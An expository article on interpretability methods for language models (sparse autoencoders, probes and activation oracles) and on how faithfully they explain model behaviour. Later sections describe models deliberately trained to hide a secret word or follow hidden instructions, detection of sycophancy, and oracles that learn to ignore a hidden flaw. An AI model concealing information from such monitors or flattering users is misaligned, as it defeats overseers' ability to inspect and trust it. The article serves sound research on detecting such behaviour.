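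Explanations can be tailored to a question without building a new method for each profession. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many of the heart specialists interviewed wanted SHAP for a quick overview and counterfactual explanations for harder cases. Counterfactual explanations show what change would alter the prediction. Both methods are general-purpose, and the clinicians' expertise was in knowing when to use each.

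## Evidence from inside language models

Researchers can examine a large language model's activations as well as its input. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word). They are hard to interpret directly because the model represents more concepts than a layer has numbers, so each number contributes to many unrelated concepts. Tools for interpreting activations usually have to learn from examples. Developers can train these tools on text of every kind or from a single field, and for one question or many.

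### How sparse autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few learned features:

$$x\approx\hat x=b+\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

A feature here is a pattern inside the model, not a part of its input. Each $d_i$ is a list of numbers that represents one feature, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. The number of features, $M$, is usually much larger than the number of values in $x$, but only a small share of them are active at once. A typical version learns features that minimize

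$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of active features}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of each active feature. A person or a language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "bone fractures".

Researchers commonly measure fidelity in two ways. The first is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains:

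$$\text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x-\hat x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

For the second, they put the reconstruction back into the language model in place of the real activation and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

$L$ is the model's average prediction error, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the error when zeros replace the activation. If the error is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros, the loss recovered is 1 − 0.4/8, or 95%.

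Because $M$ is fixed, an autoencoder can't represent everything in detail. When trained on broad text, it reduces its error most by using its features for common patterns, which leaves few for rare ones. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Templeton and colleagues. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

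Adding features can also create problems. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out that an autoencoder with too few features misses some concepts or combines several into one feature, while one with too many has features that never activate or that duplicate each other.

### An autoencoder for medicine

O'Neill and colleagues narrowed the text instead. They collected about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) and trained autoencoders on the activations this text produced in two open language models, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. They compared these autoencoders with GemmaScope, a public collection trained on broad text for the same models.

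On medical text, the specialist autoencoders explained about 15–20% more variance than the general ones at every level of sparsity, and they also recovered more of the loss. The weak form of the claim predicts this, since the general autoencoders' features were divided among many subjects.

To test whether the features were interpretable, O'Neill and colleagues had a language model write a label for each feature and then used the label to predict which passages would activate it. They report higher F1 scores for the medical autoencoder, but in the examples they list, the ten medical features and the nine GemmaScope features both average 0.95. The medical list includes infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the ear, while the GemmaScope list includes the word "often" and forms of the verb "get". A doctor would probably find the medical list more useful, but a good label shows only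 that people understand when a feature is active, not that the feature affects the model's answers.

The last part of the study examined what the autoencoders had missed. If a linear formula can predict an autoencoder's reconstruction error from the original activation, the autoencoder has probably left out features it could have represented. The medical autoencoders' errors were less predictable in this way, which suggests they had captured more of the linear structure in medical text.

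O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical autoencoders leave a smaller and more purely nonlinear remainder. But in their own measurements, the medical autoencoders left a larger share of the activations' variance unexplained once the linear prediction was added to the reconstruction. Suppose a general autoencoder misses 40% of the variance and the linear prediction recovers three-fifths of that, leaving 16%. A medical autoencoder misses only 25%, but the prediction recovers just a fifth of that, leaving 20%. The medical autoencoder then explains more than the general one on its own, but less once the prediction is added. The prediction adds no readable features, so the medical autoencoder still gives the more complete explanation, although some of what the general autoencoder missed was easy to recover.

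### Would the advantage survive outside medicine?

O'Neill and colleagues report testing their medical autoencoders only on medical text, where training on medical text is an advantage. The autoencoders may do much worse than GemmaScope on legal contracts or everyday conversation. That would not matter to a hospital that uses the language model only for clinical questions, unless the model's answers also depended on something outside medicine, such as the user's tone or an instruction to be brief. The medical autoencoders might have no feature for it. The no-free-lunch theorem is a reason for the same concern about surrogates that fit one neighbourhood well.

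Even the result on medical text may be somewhat inflated. The interpretability test used 49 million tokens from the same collection of about 50 million that supplied the training text, so it almost certainly included passages the autoencoders had already seen. The collection is also narrow. About 183,000 of the examples came from a single set of medical entrance exam questions, and the researchers put every example into a uniform format. The specialized autoencoders may therefore have gained partly from learning the format of multiple-choice questions. Training one autoencoder on law exam questions and another on the same amount of broad text, with the same procedure, would help separate the effect of medical content from the effects of format and training.

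A smaller experiment showed that broad training can have advantages even on specialized data. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) trained autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 on either general web text or a dataset about words with several meanings, then tested both kinds on that dataset. At all three sizes, the specialized autoencoders had higher precision, but the general ones had higher recall. The better choice therefore depended on whether false alarms or omissions mattered more.

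*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested specialist autoencoders for medical document search on datasets they had not been trained on. Without a tight limit on active features, larger models did better on their training dataset but not on new ones. With at most 256 active features, the smallest models did as well as or better than larger ones on every dataset. Sparsity therefore seems to reduce the risk of overfitting to one dataset. But the tests measured the quality of the search results, not how faithfully the features describe the search model.

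### Reconstruction is not explanation

Variance explained gives the most weight to whatever varies most in the activations, which may not be what determines the model's answer. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, with variances of 99 and 1, and the answer depends only on the second. An autoencoder that reproduces the first part perfectly and ignores the second explains 99% of the variance but captures nothing that the answer depends on.

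The two fidelity measures can also respond differently to the same change. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained general autoencoders for the Qwen3 language models. Doubling the target number of active features from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally helped the language model keep its original performance.

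Loss recovered comes closer to measuring fidelity because it depends on what the model does with the reconstruction. But it averages over predictions of every token, most of which have nothing to do with a particular decision. It can also look high when the damage is serious, because its baseline is the model with a layer's activations replaced by zeros, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction does much better. O'Neill and colleagues mention that inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 made it predict text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

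A better test is to change a feature and observe what the model does. O'Neill and colleagues write in their discussion that such interventions worked better with the medical features, but they report no results from them and leave the search for causal circuits to future work. They also cite a finding by Kissane and colleagues that autoencoders trained on general text lacked features for refusing a request, while those trained on chats had them. That omission would be serious for anyone studying safety, but it does not seem inevitable. He and colleagues trained their autoencoders on educational web pages and still found features that made the Qwen3 models refuse requests when activated.

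*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that study the inside of language models, tests causal claims more systematically. In one task, the model reads a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone an apple, and should name Mary as the recipient. A method has to find the part of the activations that carries particular information, such as which name is correct. Replacing that part with its counterpart from another sentence should then change the answer in a predictable way. The method that found the causes of the model's answers most accurately was tailored to the question. It learned from examples in which the researchers had specified in advance the variable they were looking for. The more general features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the individual numbers in the activations.

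Average scores can also hide problems with the most important features. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features responsible for the largest share of activity were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. In the median autoencoder, ten features out of thousands accounted for 7.8% of the activity on an input, but a test that counts every feature equally gives those ten almost no weight.

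Natural language autoencoders have a similar gap between reconstruction and explanation. One language model describes an activation in ordinary English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Developers train the pair to minimize reconstruction error and score it by variance explained (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). But a description can help rebuild an activation and still be partly false. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes earlier work in which the explanations contained false claims about the text the model had read, and further training did not make such claims less common. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the explanations could reveal, for example, that a hint had misled a model. Every test score improved early in training, but some later fell.

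### Several experts in one autoencoder

If general autoencoders lose detail because they run out of features, one remedy is to give them more features but use only some of them at a time. In a *multi-expert autoencoder*, a small routing program sends each activation to a few of many smaller autoencoders, called experts. This makes room for rare concepts without adding computation.

Early versions sent each activation to only one expert, and the experts often learned the same features. Scale SAE, introduced in *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), uses at least two experts at a time and keeps only the most active features among all of them. It also amplifies each feature's differences from the average feature of its expert, which discourages duplicates.

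Scale SAE has 24,576 features and was trained on GPT-2 activations from general web text. An ordinary autoencoder using the same amount of computation could have only 768. With 32, 64 and 128 active features, Scale SAE's reconstruction error on general text was 37%, 42% and 43% lower than that of the next-best method. It also had the lowest error in nearly all settings on a set of difficult biomedical questions, although it was not trained specifically on biomedical text. An older multi-expert version with the same number of features did no better than the ordinary autoencoder on general text, so the number of features alone does not explain the gain.

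The improvement in loss recovered was smaller. On the biomedical questions, the two autoencoders were broadly comparable, with the ordinary one slightly ahead at four or fewer active features and Scale SAE ahead at eight or more. The large drop in reconstruction error therefore made only a modest difference to the model's predictions.

The ordinary autoencoder was also a weak baseline. It had 768 features, no more than the number of values in a GPT-2 activation, whereas autoencoders normally have many times more. Matching the computation is fair to someone mainly concerned with running costs, but Scale SAE needs far more memory than the ordinary autoencoder. Xu and colleagues did not compare it with an autoencoder trained on biomedical text, so their results do not show whether several experts can close the gap that O'Neill and colleagues found. They do suggest that part of the fidelity lost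 to breadth is due to limited capacity, which better engineering can increase.

### Explainers that answer any question

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether the model is flattering the user. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds the results. Each new property requires labelled examples.

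Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a single tool that could answer any question. An activation oracle is a copy of the language model that receives activations along with a question in English and replies in English. The researchers inserted the activations at placeholder positions in the question and trained the copy on about a million examples of three kinds. The copy had to answer questions about the instructions the original model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words just before or after the activations.

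They then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. One group had been trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. Across four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat the earlier internal methods, even though researchers had adapted those methods to each task by hand. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim that generality costs fidelity.

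Broader training even seems to have helped. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle trained on all three kinds of example did best. Karvonen and colleagues also compared two oracles trained on 400,000 examples each, and the one trained on more varied examples did better on most measures. An oracle can apply what it learns from one kind of question to another, whereas an autoencoder has to divide a fixed number of features among subjects.

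Activation oracles have done less well in comparisons with probes. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested whether an oracle could detect when the model Qwen3-32B had changed its answer to please the user. They measured AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of this behaviour than to a randomly chosen case without it. The oracle's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.60 (guessing gives 0.50), while a probe on the same activations reached 0.77. However, the researchers tested the probe on its training examples, so its real advantage was probably smaller.

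Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that poor results like these came largely from the oracles' tendency to answer "no". On one flattery task, an oracle's final answers were right only 50% of the time, but the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.83. This tendency may not fully explain the earlier result, which was already an AUC. They also raised the average score on a set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, mainly by training oracles with activations from several layers and with questions that could plausibly be answered from the activations.

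They also trained oracles on narrow tasks for which probes already existed. The oracles consistently matched simple linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. So a flexible explainer can do as well as a probe on the probe's task, but apparently only after similar specialised training.

Those tasks came from *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which compared classifiers trained for each task with GPT-5.2, a general language model that read the studied model's written reasoning. The classifiers did better on six of nine tasks. In predicting whether a model was about to stop reasoning, every probe had an AUC above 0.90 even after training on different subjects, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance. But one of the most successful classifiers overall used only word frequencies, not the model's activations, so much of the advantage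 came from having examples of the task rather than from better access to the model.

A probe can be accurate without explaining the model faithfully, because a high score shows that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. For example, if the language of a sum has no effect on the answer, a probe might still identify perfectly whether the sum is in French or English, but it would reveal nothing about how the model adds. Changing the activations along the direction that the probe found, then checking whether the answer changes, would test whether the model uses the information.

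An oracle can also fail by answering without really reading the activations. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B logic and maths problems, some with a necessary fact missing, and arranged for the same words to appear in the model's reasoning whether or not the fact was there. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing, and it never correctly identified what was missing. It may have been reconstructing the nearby words and guessing from them. In another experiment, the answers were as good or better when the activations were removed, so a correct answer may not be an explanation of the model.

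### When a tailored explainer does worse

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles did worse when they trained on the same model they would later explain. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then trained oracles on activations from different versions. The table shows how often each kind of oracle identified the word when the model had trained only on this game.

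| Model whose activations the oracle learned from | Exact word (%) | Word or a close match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret | 94 | 99 |
| Model with a different secret word | 71 | 86 |
| Model with the same secret word | 35 | 51 |

Simple probes could still detect the secret word inside the oracle that failed to report it, so the information had reached the oracle even though it was missing from the answer. That oracle probably learned to ignore the word's trace because the trace was present in all of its training activations, whatever the question, and so never helped to distinguish one answer from another.

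The effect was smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the word instead of giving hints, and the study covered only five secret words on one small model. Still, it reveals a risk in training an explainer on a model with a hidden flaw. If the flaw affects every training example, the explainer may learn to treat it as normal and fail to report it. Comparing its answers with those of an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model could expose the omission, if that version did not have the flaw.
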